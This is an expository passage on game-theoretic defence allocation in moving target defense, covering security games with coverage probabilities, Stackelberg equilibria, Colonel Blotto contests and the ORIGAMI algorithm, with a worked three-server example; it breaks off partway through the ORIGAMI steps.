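# Allocating a limited defence across targets in moving target defense: game models with coverage probabilities and asymmetric payoffs

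## The allocation problem and its four payoffs per target

Moving target defense (MTD) protects a computer system by changing which parts are guarded, where assets sit or which configuration the system runs, so that an attacker's knowledge becomes outdated. This creates an allocation problem. Suppose an organisation runs three servers but can afford only one protection service, such as an intrusion detection system that inspects traffic. The service can guard one server at a time, and an attacker can strike any of the three.

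If the service always stays on the most valuable server, an attacker who watches for long enough will notice and strike one of the others. If the service moves at random, the attacker can learn at most how often each server is protected. The organisation then has to choose how often to protect each one. Equal shares need not be the best choice, because the servers differ in how much a break-in would harm the organisation and how much it would benefit the attacker.

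### What moves

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces moving target defense to fault-tolerant computing in the 1970s, when engineers ran several independently written versions of a program side by side, and to later work on reconfigurable systems and software diversity. The term came into wider use in 2009, when the US government asked the technical community for ideas that could change the balance in cybersecurity. The federal programme for networking and information technology research (NITRD) and the White House science office drew five categories from the 238 responses. One was moving target defense, described as "attacks only work once if at all".

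The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines MTD as controlled change across several dimensions of a system, meant to make attackers less certain, shorten their window of opportunity and increase the resources they need to probe and attack. Cho and colleagues describe its premise as the view that nobody can make a system perfectly secure. They compare MTD to the shell game, in which the operator shuffles three cups until the player loses track of the pea.

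The shuffling has to be random because an attacker with enough time will eventually learn any deterministic pattern and plan around it, as Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*. They describe a defence by what it switches between, when it switches and how it picks the next state. For the allocation problem, it is most useful to group defences by what moves, which gives three forms.

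A defender can move protection among fixed targets. Each intrusion detection system slows traffic, so a large network may support only a few, and the defender shifts them from node to node. Sengupta and colleagues liken this to patrols at airports and in wildlife sanctuaries. *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (2018) applies the idea to a cloud network, on the grounds that an attacker will eventually discover a static placement and avoid it.

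Assets can move among hosts. For example, a cloud operator can move a running virtual machine, a software copy of a computer, from one physical server to another. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (2018) models these moves as a defence against malicious customers who share a server with their victim and extract information through side channels, which are indirect traces of the victim's activity.

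The defender can change the configuration while everything stays in place. For instance, a machine may alternate between operating systems, so that an attack prepared for Linux may reach it while it is running Windows. These forms can overlap. When a defender reassigns network addresses at random, the machine stays put and only its apparent location changes.

The core model in what follows is protection that moves among fixed targets. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use this setting to test their methods in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*. In one of their two applications, a single protection service migrates across K internet-connected devices, as in the three-server case but with more servers.

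### Players, probabilities and payoffs

The mathematics came from physical security. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) presents a compact model for problems such as assigning dog teams to airport terminals and air marshals to flights. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same payoff structure to computer systems.

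The game has two players, a defender and an attacker, and K targets. The defender chooses a coverage probability x_k for each target k, the chance that the target is protected when the attack comes. Each x_k lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to the budget, the number of protection units available. With one unit, the sum is 1 and the possible allocations form a simplex, the set of all non-negative allocations with a fixed total. The attacker chooses an attack probability y_k for each target, and these add up to 1.

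Coverage of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over servers A, B and C means that the service is on A with probability one half at the moment of attack. An attacker may know all three probabilities and still not know where the service is at any given moment. A published rota that puts the service on A for thirty minutes of every hour would not hide its location, because an attacker with the rota would wait for the other thirty minutes.

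With more than one unit, the defender randomises over whole assignments of units to targets, and the coverage probabilities summarise how often each target is covered. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) give the example of a defender with two units who covers targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 2 and 3 the other half. The coverage probabilities are (0.5, 1, 0.5), which add up to the number of units.

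This summary is enough because of a simplifying assumption about payoffs. In the model, the result of an attack depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether that target is covered. Protection elsewhere makes no difference to it. Four numbers per target therefore describe everything at stake:

- Uc_d(k), the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes target k while it is covered;
- Uu_d(k), the defender's payoff if the attacker strikes it while it is uncovered;
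- Uc_a(k), the attacker's payoff from striking it while it is covered;
- Uu_a(k), the attacker's payoff from striking it while it is uncovered.

The expected payoffs weight these numbers by their probabilities:

U_d(x, y) = Σ_k y_k [x_k Uc_d(k) + (1 − x_k) Uu_d(k)]

U_a(x, y) = Σ_k y_k [x_k Uc_a(k) + (1 − x_k) Uu_a(k)]

The square bracket is the average result of an attack on target k, given its coverage. The sum averages over the targets that the attacker might choose. Zhang and colleagues allow a defender budget R_d other than 1, so in their formulas x_k is an amount of resource and R_d − x_k replaces 1 − x_k. When R_d = 1, the two versions coincide and x_k is again a probability.

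### Two assumptions about signs

Most papers on these games assume that cover helps the defender and hurts the attacker at every target. In symbols, for every k:

ΔU_d(k) = Uc_d(k) − Uu_d(k) > 0

ΔU_a(k) = Uu_a(k) − Uc_a(k) > 0

These differences, called payoff swings, measure how much each player's payoff at a target changes between covered and uncovered. They shorten the expressions in square brackets. On average, an attack on target k gives the attacker Uu_a(k) − x_k ΔU_a(k) and the defender Uu_d(k) + x_k ΔU_d(k). More coverage lowers the attacker's payoff and raises the defender's, at rates that may differ between players and across targets.

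*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) includes the same two conditions in its definition of a security game. Cheng and colleagues state only the defender's condition as a standing assumption. Neither condition fixes the sign of any payoff. An attacker might gain a little from striking a covered server, and a defender might lose something even when its protection works, such as the cost of cleaning up.

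The conditions also don't make the game zero-sum, which would require one player's gain to equal the other's loss in every outcome. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the attacker gains 30 and the defender loses 20 if an attack on a target succeeds. If the target is covered, the attacker loses 10 and the defender gains 5. Real conflicts are like this because the two sides care about different things. Korzhyk and colleagues cite the risk analyst Vicki Bier's point that an attacker may weigh the cost of mounting an attack, or a target's propaganda value, when neither matters much to the defender.

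In a zero-sum game, minimising the attacker's best payoff and maximising the defender's guaranteed payoff lead to the same coverage, but in other games the two can differ. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with one protection unit and three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker but carry different stakes for the defender. Covering each target with probability 1/3 keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, but ignores the differences in the defender's stakes. The defender gets the best guarantee for its own payoff by covering the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

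### A running example

The following illustrative payoffs apply to the three servers, with one protection unit to share among them.

| Server | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker's swing | Defender's swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 2 | −10 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 6 | −4 | 3 | −6 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 1 | −8 | 5 | 9 |

Both sign assumptions hold in every row. Both players rank A as the most important target, but they rank B and C differently. The attacker values an uncovered B twice as highly as an uncovered C, while the defender would lose more at C. This might be because C holds records that are expensive for the defender to lose but hard for the attacker to sell.

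### Strategies and equilibria

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as guarding A. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and a target's coverage probability is the probability that the defender guards it under the defender's mixed strategy. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy.

The example shows why the defender has to mix. If the defender always guards A, the attacker's best response is to attack B, worth 6. The defender would then rather guard B, but the attacker would respond by switching to A, worth 8, and the defender would want to return to A, so no pair of definite choices is stable.

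A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, that the players choose without seeing each other's choice. In the example, both players must randomise in equilibrium. If the attacker were certain to strike A, the defender would put all its coverage there, and the attacker would do better to strike elsewhere.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the defender first commits to its coverage probabilities, anticipating the attacker's response. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not which targets are actually covered, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff for itself. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, it picks the one that is best for the defender. This order of play is meant to represent an attacker who carries out surveillance before acting.

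The example shows that breaking ties in the defender's favour is a mild assumption. Under coverage of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the attacker expects 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 from server A, 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3 from B and 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2 from C. Servers A and B form the attack set, the targets that give the attacker its highest expected payoff, and 3 is the common attack value. The defender expects −4 from an attack on A and −3.3 from an attack on B, so the rule selects B. A defender unwilling to rely on this rule could shift one percentage point of coverage from C to A. The attacker would then expect only 2.9 from A and strictly prefer B, and the defender would still expect −3.3.

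One reason Kiekintveld and colleagues give for using the strong version of the equilibrium is that the leader can often induce the favourable choice with a tiny adjustment. The other is that a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the attacker breaks ties against the defender, may not exist.

The coverage in this illustration improves on always guarding A, which leaves the defender with a payoff of −6 once the attacker switches to B. A better split exists, and Kiekintveld and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the optimal one.

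Commitment can be valuable in itself. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a small non-security game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the row player chooses a, which gives it a higher payoff than b whatever the column player does. The column player therefore chooses c, and both receive 1. If the row player can instead commit to playing a and b with equal probability, the column player expects 0.5 from either column. An SSE breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the column player chooses d and the row player expects 2.5. In any game, the leader's payoff in an SSE is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its Nash strategy.

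### Why the attacker concentrates on one target

Once the coverage probabilities are fixed, each square bracket in the attacker's formula is just a number. If v_k stands for the bracket at target k, the attacker's expected payoff is

U_a = y_1 v_1 + y_2 v_2 + … + y_K v_K.

This expression is linear in the attacker's allocation. Since the y_k are non-negative and add up to 1, it is a weighted average of the v_k and cannot exceed the largest v_k. The attacker can always reach that maximum by putting the whole allocation on one best target.

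Under coverage of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an attacker who spreads its effort evenly over the three servers expects a payoff of (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.67. Attacking only A, only B, or any mixture of the two gives 3. The attacker's expected payoff is the same however it divides its effort within the attack set, and falls if it puts any effort outside it.

Kiekintveld and colleagues use this property to restrict the attacker to a single target when they compute an SSE, and neither player loses value as a result. The same reasoning applies to an attacker with several units of effort, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues, where the y_k add up to a budget R_a. Each unit earns the same return at a given target regardless of how many others are spent there, so the attacker loses nothing by putting them all on the best target.

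In a Nash equilibrium the attacker may still have to randomise, as it does in the three-server example. Although the attacker gains nothing directly from randomising, its mixture keeps the defender's coverage a best response, so neither side has a reason to change strategy.

The result assumes constant returns to effort. If a second unit of effort at a target achieved less than the first, or if the outcome depended on which side had sent more, an attacker could do better by dividing its effort among targets, as players do in Blotto games.

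## Dividing forces between battlefields: Blotto games from 1921 and graded protection

In a Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed stock of force among several battlefields without seeing how the other divides its own. Whoever sends more force to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to maximise the total value of the battlefields it wins. Protection is an amount of force rather than a probability, so a target with three units of defence withstands an attack of two units but falls to an attack of four.

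Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921, several years before John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe Borel's version as a contest between two players with equal forces over three equally valuable battlefields. Even in this simple case, a player has to randomise. If one side always splits six units as (2, 2, 2), the other can send (3, 3, 0) and win two of the three battlefields.

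*A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, describes a game in which Colonel Blotto and an enemy fight over hills that may differ in value. Gross and Wagner solved the game for two hills with any forces. For equal forces, they also solved it for three hills and for any number of equally valuable hills.

Their solution for three equal hills is geometric. Blotto draws an equilateral triangle with one side for each hill, inscribes a circle in it and erects a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a point at random on the hemisphere's surface, drops it straight down into the triangle, and divides his forces in proportion to the point's distances from the three sides. These distances always add to the same total, so he uses exactly his budget. The force on any one hill is uniformly distributed between zero and two thirds of the budget.

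Because this distribution is uniform, each unit the enemy sends to a hill, up to the two-thirds limit, adds the same amount to its chance of winning that hill, whichever hill it is. An enemy with the same budget as Blotto can therefore expect to win no more than half the hills, however it divides its forces.

### When one side has less

Unequal forces on three or more battlefields remained unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson found the equilibrium for equally valuable battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, restate the result. Let S be the stronger side's budget, W the weaker side's and n the number of battlefields, and let M = 2S/n. On any one battlefield, for every amount s between 0 and M:

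Probability that the stronger side sends at most s = s/M

Probability that the weaker side sends at most s = (1 − W/S) + (W/S)(s/M)

The stronger side draws its force on each battlefield uniformly between 0 and M. The weaker side sends nothing with probability 1 − W/S, and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution. On average the weaker side wins nW/(2S) battlefields.

With budgets of 12 and 6 and six battlefields, M = 4. The stronger side sends between 0 and 4 units to each battlefield, 2 on average. The weaker side sends nothing to a given battlefield half the time and between 0 and 4 units the rest of the time.

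Both sides can do this with Gross and Wagner's hemisphere. The weaker side picks three battlefields at random and divides its 6 units among them. The stronger side splits the battlefields into two groups of three and divides 6 units within each group. Each side is equally likely to win each of the three contested battlefields, so the weaker side wins 1.5 battlefields on average. The stronger side wins 4.5, including the three that the weaker side abandoned.

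The weaker side has to abandon some battlefields because a thin spread is easy to beat. If it sent a random amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 units, to each of the six battlefields, it would use 6 units on average, but the stronger side could win them all by putting 2 units on each. If the weaker side instead leaves each battlefield empty half the time, it can send up to 4 units when it does compete there.

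Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give a short argument for why neither side can improve on these strategies. In the example, the weaker side wins a battlefield with probability s/4 if it sends s units, so its 6 units win at most 6/4 = 1.5 battlefields on average, however it divides them. The stronger side wins a battlefield with probability 1/2 + s/8 if it sends s units, so its 12 units win at most 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 of the six battlefields on average. The equilibrium strategies reach both limits.

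The formula holds for three or more battlefields when W/S is greater than 2/n and no greater than 1. With a 2:1 budget ratio, it therefore applies only to five or more battlefields. Roberson's *Errata* (2010) gives the solution for W/S from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n, which includes three battlefields at 2:1. In that case, the weaker side skips each battlefield with probability 1/3 and otherwise sends any amount up to its whole budget. It wins 2/9 of the battlefields on average, slightly less than the 1/4 that the main formula would give. Kovenock and Roberson note that if the stronger side has at least n times the weaker side's budget, it can match the weaker side's entire force on every battlefield and win them all.

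Unequal values make the problem harder. Bichler and Ghosh find exact equilibria quickly if no battlefield holds more than W/(2S) of the total value, or a quarter when the budgets are 2:1. For all other cases where both sides agree on each battlefield's value, they give the first efficient method for approximating an equilibrium to any chosen accuracy. Rounding forces to a grid can give a poor approximation. In one of their two-battlefield examples, a player facing the grid's exact equilibrium can gain 1/12 of the total value by choosing an amount between grid points, however fine the grid.

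### Graded protection

Under the Blotto rule, a tiny extra force can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Computer defences rarely work like this. More monitoring usually lowers an attacker's success rate without cutting it to zero.

The simplest graded rule is the lottery rule, under which a side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total effort there. An attacker who commits three units against one unit of defence succeeds three times in four. Kovenock and Roberson report Lawrence Friedman's 1958 result that, under this rule, when both sides agree on the targets' values, each divides its budget in proportion to value and neither needs to randomise. A side with half the other's budget wins a third of the total value, compared with a quarter in the six-battlefield Blotto game.

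Xu and Lui (2022), in *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game*, build a more general model for network attacks such as phishing and mobile malware. Target k has a value w_k, which is what the victims lose and the attacker gains if an attack succeeds. The attacker spends effort a_k there and the defender d_k, within budgets R_a and R_d, and each side may also pay a cost per unit. An attack efficiency f(a_k) and a defence efficiency g(d_k) translate effort into effect. Both start at zero and rise with effort, with diminishing returns. Xu and Lui combine them in two ways:

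- product form: probability of a breach = f(a_k) × [1 − g(d_k)];
- proportion form: probability of a breach = f(a_k) / [f(a_k) + g(d_k)].

The product form suits a case where f is the share of users that a phishing campaign would deceive and g is the chance that the defender detects it first. In equilibrium, each side divides its budget so that it would gain the same from one more unit at every target where it is active. Both sides concentrate on the most valuable targets and may ignore the rest. The defender never guards a target that the attacker ignores, and among the targets it guards, it allocates more to the more valuable ones.

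The attacker's division is less obvious. It depends on what fraction of the remaining attack success each extra unit of defence removes:

- If the fraction shrinks as defence grows, as with 1 − g(d) = 1/(1 + θd), where θ is a positive constant, the attacker spends most where the defender does. Xu and Lui call this a "head-on confrontation".
- If the fraction is constant, as with 1 − g(d) = e^(−θd), the attacker spends the same on every defended target.
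- If the fraction grows, as with 1 − g(d) = (1 − θd)², the attacker spends less on the more valuable targets because their defences are too effective.

In an example of the constant case, two targets are worth 4 and 2, effort is costless, f(a) = 1 − e^(−a) and 1 − g(d) = e^(−d). With a budget of 1, the defender spends 0.85 on the first target and 0.15 on the second. Both targets then have an effective value of about 1.7 (4e^(−0.85) and 2e^(−0.15)), so the attacker divides its budget evenly. The defender would split any further budget evenly too. With a budget below about 0.69, the defender would guard only the first target, and the attacker would put more effort there than on the second.

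In the proportion form, both sides spend something on every target and more on the more valuable ones. Xu and Lui solve the case f(a) = a^m and g(d) = d^m, with m between 0 and 1. When both budgets are too small to cover all the effort that would be worthwhile, each side again divides its budget in proportion to value. The chance of a breach is then the same at every target:

R_a^m / (R_a^m + R_d^m)

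Each side divides its budget according to the targets' values, and the ratio of the budgets determines how often attacks succeed. If the defender has twice the attacker's budget, an attack succeeds with probability 1/3 when m = 1 and about 0.41 when m = 1/2, where returns to effort diminish faster.

A larger budget does not always help the attacker. More attack effort can lead a defender with resources in reserve to use them, and Xu and Lui show that both sides may end up worse off.

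Diminishing returns also make an attacker spread its effort when it can see the defence in advance. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) studies the lottery rule with a leader who commits first and a follower who responds, and allows the two to value targets differently. It compares the follower's response to filling a vessel with water. The follower first puts effort into the targets with the most value per unit of the leader's effort. As returns there fall, other targets become equally attractive, and the follower starts to put effort into them too.

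For instance, suppose a defender has put 4, 3 and 3 units of effort on three targets that the attacker values at 8, 6 and 3. The ratio of value to defence is 2 for the first two targets and 1 for the third. An attacker with a budget of 1 puts about 0.57 on the first target, 0.43 on the second and nothing on the third. It attacks the third only when its budget exceeds about 2.9.

### When attackers concentrate and when they spread

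Whether an attacker spreads its effort depends on how effort turns into success and on how many successes it needs.

| Effect of effort | What the attacker needs | Attacker's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns, coverage known | As much value as possible | Everything on one best target |
| Larger force wins | As much value as possible | A random subset if the attacker is weaker, all targets if it is stronger |
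| Lottery rule | As much value as possible | All targets, in proportion to value |
| Larger force wins | A single breach | One target, chosen at random |
| Lottery rule | A single breach | All targets equally |
| Lottery rule | A breach of every layer | Every layer |

The two single-breach cases describe networks that fail when any one part fails. Kovenock and Roberson cover both cases when each unit of effort reduces a player's payoff, provided the defender values the network highly enough relative to the attacker. When the larger force wins, the defender puts the same randomly chosen amount on every target. Attacking a second target with the same force would then double the attacker's effort without improving its chances, since both attacks would succeed or both would fail. Under the lottery rule, each attack has an independent chance of success, so the attacker does better by attacking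 every target.

A network that fails when any one target is breached is hard to defend. In Paarporn and Marden's version, where the larger force wins and budgets only have to hold on average, a defender of n targets does as well as it would in an ordinary contest for value against an attacker with n times the actual budget. With equal budgets and five targets, the network stays secure only 10% of the time.

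When defences are layered, the attacker rather than the defender has to divide their effort. *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense* (Atkinson and Kress, 2023) models an intruder who must get through an outer and an inner layer undetected, and who will certainly fail if they neglect either. A defender who knows the intruder's allocation may do best by putting everything into one layer, if the intruder is much weaker there.

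The first row of the table is the four-payoff model with coverage probabilities. Xu and Lui include a closely related model with constant returns, in which the players move simultaneously and their efforts are the probabilities of attacking and inspecting a target. Suppose budgets are scarce, the two targets are worth 4 and 2, and the defender inspects each target some of the time. The attacker then strikes the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, whereas under the lottery rule it would put two thirds of its effort on the first. The probabilities under constant returns serve only to make inspecting either target equally worthwhile for the defender, as in the three-server game.

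A coverage probability measures how often a target is protected, but not how much force would overcome the protection. In the running example, an attack on server A while it is covered is worth −2 to the attacker, whether it comes from one machine or a thousand. Under the lottery rule, by contrast, 4 units of defence stop half of the attacks made with 4 units of effort, but only a quarter of those made with 12. The coverage model therefore suits a protection service that is either on a server or absent from it, and whose effectiveness doesn't depend on the size of the attack. Where defenders can add staff or computing power gradually, and attackers can increase their effort in response, the outcome also depends on how much each side commits.

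## Coverage probabilities and how to compute them, 2006 to 2009

When a protection service is either on a server or absent from it, the defender's strategy is a probability for each possible assignment of its units to servers. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to find the best strategy to commit to in any two-player game with a finite list of actions. In a security game, their method finds the best defender strategy for each target among those that make that target the attacker's best choice. The defender then keeps the best of these strategies.

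Each of these steps is a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Computers solve linear programs quickly if they are not too large, but these have one variable for every assignment. Kiekintveld and colleagues put the number at roughly 800 for the dog teams at Los Angeles International Airport, which is manageable. With 100 targets and 10 identical units, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose which targets to guard, and storing one probability for each would take well over 100 terabytes.

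### One probability per target

Kiekintveld and colleagues removed the list by assuming that an attack's result depends only on the target and whether it is covered. Suppose two units protect four servers. The defender could guard A and B half the time and C and D the other half, or A and C half the time and B and D the other half. Each server has coverage 0.5 either way. Since the attacker strikes only one server, neither player's expected payoff depends on which servers the defender guards together.

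For 100 targets and 10 units, the defender therefore has to choose only 100 numbers, and 400 payoffs describe the whole game.

With one unit, the coverage probabilities lie in a simplex. For three servers this is a triangle, and its corners are the three definite choices: always A, always B and always C. With M identical units, the conditions are

0 ≤ x_k ≤ 1 for every target k, and x_1 + x_2 + … + x_K ≤ M.

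The upper limit of 1 on each server's coverage is new. With one unit, the budget already implies this limit. With two units, the model must include it separately, because a second unit on the same server adds nothing. For two units and four servers, the allocations that use the whole budget form an octahedron whose six corners are the six pairs of servers the defender could guard.

The defender must also be able to carry out every allocation in this set, and Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that it can by examining the set's corners. At any corner where the defender uses its whole budget, all the coverage probabilities except possibly one must be 0 or 1. The probabilities add up to M, a whole number, so the remaining one must also be 0 or 1. Each such corner therefore assigns the M units to M particular targets. Any other allocation that uses the whole budget is a weighted average of these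 corners, so the defender can carry it out by choosing among their assignments at random, using the weights as probabilities.

### From probabilities to a schedule

If the units are identical, the defender can easily draw an assignment without listing the corners. Suppose it has two units and wants coverage of (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) over servers A, B and C. It lays the three probabilities end to end on a line of length 2, so that A runs from 0 to 0.8, B from 0.8 to 1.4 and C from 1.4 to 2. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and guards the servers at u and u + 1.

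| Random number u | Servers guarded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | A and B | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | A and C | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | B and C | 0.2 |

The defender guards A in the first two cases, which have a total probability of 0.8, and guards B and C with probability 0.6 each. The same server never comes up twice in one draw, because no stretch is longer than 1. The defender makes a new draw for each period, so past assignments don't help the attacker predict the next one.

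Units may also differ in which targets they can protect, as when one intrusion detection system might run on any server and another only on Linux machines. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) handle this case using a table with a row for each unit and a column for each target. Each entry is the probability that the unit guards the target, and no row or column sums to more than 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table is a mixture of definite assignments in which each unit guards at most one target and each target has at most one unit. The number of assignments in the mixture grows at most with the square of the number of units and targets, so the defender can compute and store them.

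Scheduling constraints shrink the set of coverage probabilities that the defender can achieve. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, there are three flights and one air marshal, who can fly either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. Because both tours include flight 2, the marshal cannot cover flights 1 and 3 with probability 0.5 each and leave flight 2 uncovered, even though these probabilities add up to the budget.

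Coverage probabilities can satisfy every constraint the defender has written down and still correspond to no schedule. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give an example with four targets and two units. One unit can guard targets 1 and 2 together or 3 and 4 together. The other can guard 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each unit uses its two options equally often, every target seems to have a coverage probability of 1. But whichever options the units take, they overlap on one target, so they cover only three of the four.

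How hard it is to find the best strategy depends on how many targets each unit covers at once and whether the units are interchangeable. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr classify the cases as follows, where "fast" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No fast method exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP.

| | One target per unit | Pairs drawn from two groups | Any pairs | Three or more targets per unit |
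|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | Fast | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Units that differ | Fast | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Air marshals who take an outbound flight and a return flight cover pairs of flights drawn from two groups. If the marshals also have different home airports, their allocation problem is NP-hard in the worst case. But Kiekintveld and colleagues found that, on realistic flight data, even simple heuristics produced schedules close to the optimal coverage probabilities.

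### Equalising the attacker's payoff

The rest of the calculation assumes identical units that each guard one target. If target k is guarded with probability x_k, attacking it gives the attacker Uu_a(k) − x_k ΔU_a(k) on average, where Uu_a(k) is the attacker's payoff when the target is unguarded and ΔU_a(k) is how much that payoff falls when it is guarded.

Suppose the defender is spending coverage on a target that the attacker values strictly less than its best option. The defender could take a little of this coverage and spread it over the attack set. The attacker's best payoff would fall, and the neglected target would still be unattractive if the change were small enough. A defender who wants to hold the attacker's best payoff as low as possible therefore spends nothing outside the attack set. Inside it, every target offers the same common attack value v:

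Uu_a(k) − x_k ΔU_a(k) = v

Solving for the coverage probability gives

x_k = [Uu_a(k) − v] / ΔU_a(k).

The numerator is how much the defender must lower the attacker's payoff at target k, and the denominator is how much full coverage would lower it. A target needs a lot of coverage if it is very attractive when uncovered, or if full coverage would lower the attacker's payoff only a little.

The budget determines v. If the defender uses all M units and no target reaches full coverage, the coverage probabilities of the attack set add up to M, and rearranging gives

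v = [Σ Uu_a(k)/ΔU_a(k) − M] / Σ 1/ΔU_a(k),

where both sums run over the attack set.

It remains to find out which targets belong to that set. If a target's uncovered payoff is below v, the formula gives it negative coverage. Such a target is unattractive even without protection, so the defender drops it, gives it zero coverage and calculates v again from the remaining targets. The new v is higher, so a dropped target never has to come back. At the other end, the formula gives more than 1 if the attacker would earn more than v from a target even when it is covered. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, combine these cases by cutting the formula off at 0 and 1:

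x_k(v) = min{1, max{0, [Uu_a(k) − v] / ΔU_a(k)}}

This also gives a test of whether the defender can hold the attacker to a proposed value v. The defender can do so if the sum of x_k(v) over all targets is no more than M and v is no lower than the attacker's payoff from any covered target. The sum falls as v rises, so the defender can narrow down the lowest achievable v by trying a few values.

### Why a low attacker payoff is good for the defender

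The calculation so far minimises the attacker's payoff. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that this produces a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) even in a game that isn't zero-sum, provided the two sign assumptions hold, so that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Suppose the attacker strikes B in the solution. The defender would do better if B had more coverage and the attacker still struck it. But extra coverage would make B less attractive than the other targets in the attack set, so the attacker would switch. To keep B in the set, the defender would have to raise coverage on all the others too, and it has no budget left. The same argument applies to every other target in the set. The defender also can't get the attacker to strike a target outside the set, because that would require lowering v to that target's uncovered payoff, which would exceed the budget.

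Including as many targets as possible in the attack set can't hurt the defender, because the attacker breaks ties by choosing the target in the set that is best for the defender.

### The running example

For the three servers, the attacker's uncovered payoffs are 8, 6 and 3, and its swings are 10, 10 and 5. With all three in the attack set, the coverage probabilities add up to

(8 − v)/10 + (6 − v)/10 + (3 − v)/5 = 2 − 0.4v.

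One protection unit means that 2 − 0.4v = 1, so v = 2.5. The coverage probabilities are:

- A: (8 − 2.5)/10 = 0.55
- B: (6 − 2.5)/10 = 0.35
- C: (3 − 2.5)/5 = 0.10

All three coverage probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no target needs to be dropped or capped. The defender's expected payoffs are −10 + 0.55 × 12 = −3.4 from an attack on A, −6 + 0.35 × 9 = −2.85 from one on B, and −8 + 0.10 × 9 = −7.1 from one on C. The attacker is indifferent between the servers, so the tie-breaking rule selects B, and the defender's SSE payoff is −2.85.

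The earlier example allocation, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), gave the defender −3.3. The defender would have got the same payoff without the 0.2 of coverage on C, because even an unprotected C would have been worth 3 to the attacker, no more than A or B. The optimal allocation moves half of that coverage to A and B.

With two units, 2 − 0.4v = 2, so v = 0 and the coverage is (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), the allocation used above to draw a schedule. The defender expects −0.4 from an attack on A, −0.6 from one on B and −2.6 from one on C, so the tie-break now selects A. Given the defender's swings, the coverage added each time v falls by 1 improves the defender's payoff by 1.2 at A and 0.9 at B, so A eventually overtakes B.

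Suppose that C holds less interesting data, so the attacker's payoffs are 1 if it is uncovered and −4 if it is covered. The swing is still 5. With one unit and all three servers in the calculation, v = 1.5, which gives C a coverage of (1 − 1.5)/5 = −0.1. Coverage cannot be negative, so the defender drops C. For A and B alone, 1.4 − 0.2v = 1, so v = 2 and the coverage is (0.6, 0.4, 0). An unprotected C is worth only 1 to the attacker, which is less than v, so it belongs outside the attack set. The tie-break selects B, and the defender expects −2.4, up from −2.85 because C no longer uses any protection.

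### ORIGAMI

Kiekintveld and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference). It builds the attack set from the most attractive target downwards:

1. Sort the targets by the attacker's uncovered payoff and start with the highest one in the attack set.
2. Calculate how much extra coverage would bring every target in the set down to the uncovered payoff of the next target on the list.
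3. If the budget is large enough and no target would reach full coverage, add this coverage, admit the next target and return to step 2.
4. If the budget is too small, or no targets remain on the list, divide what is left among the targets in the set in proportion to 1/ΔU_a(k). Their payoffs to the attacker then fall together.
5. If a target reaches full coverage first, stop lowering v at the attacker's covered payoff there, and use the formula to set the coverage of the other targets.

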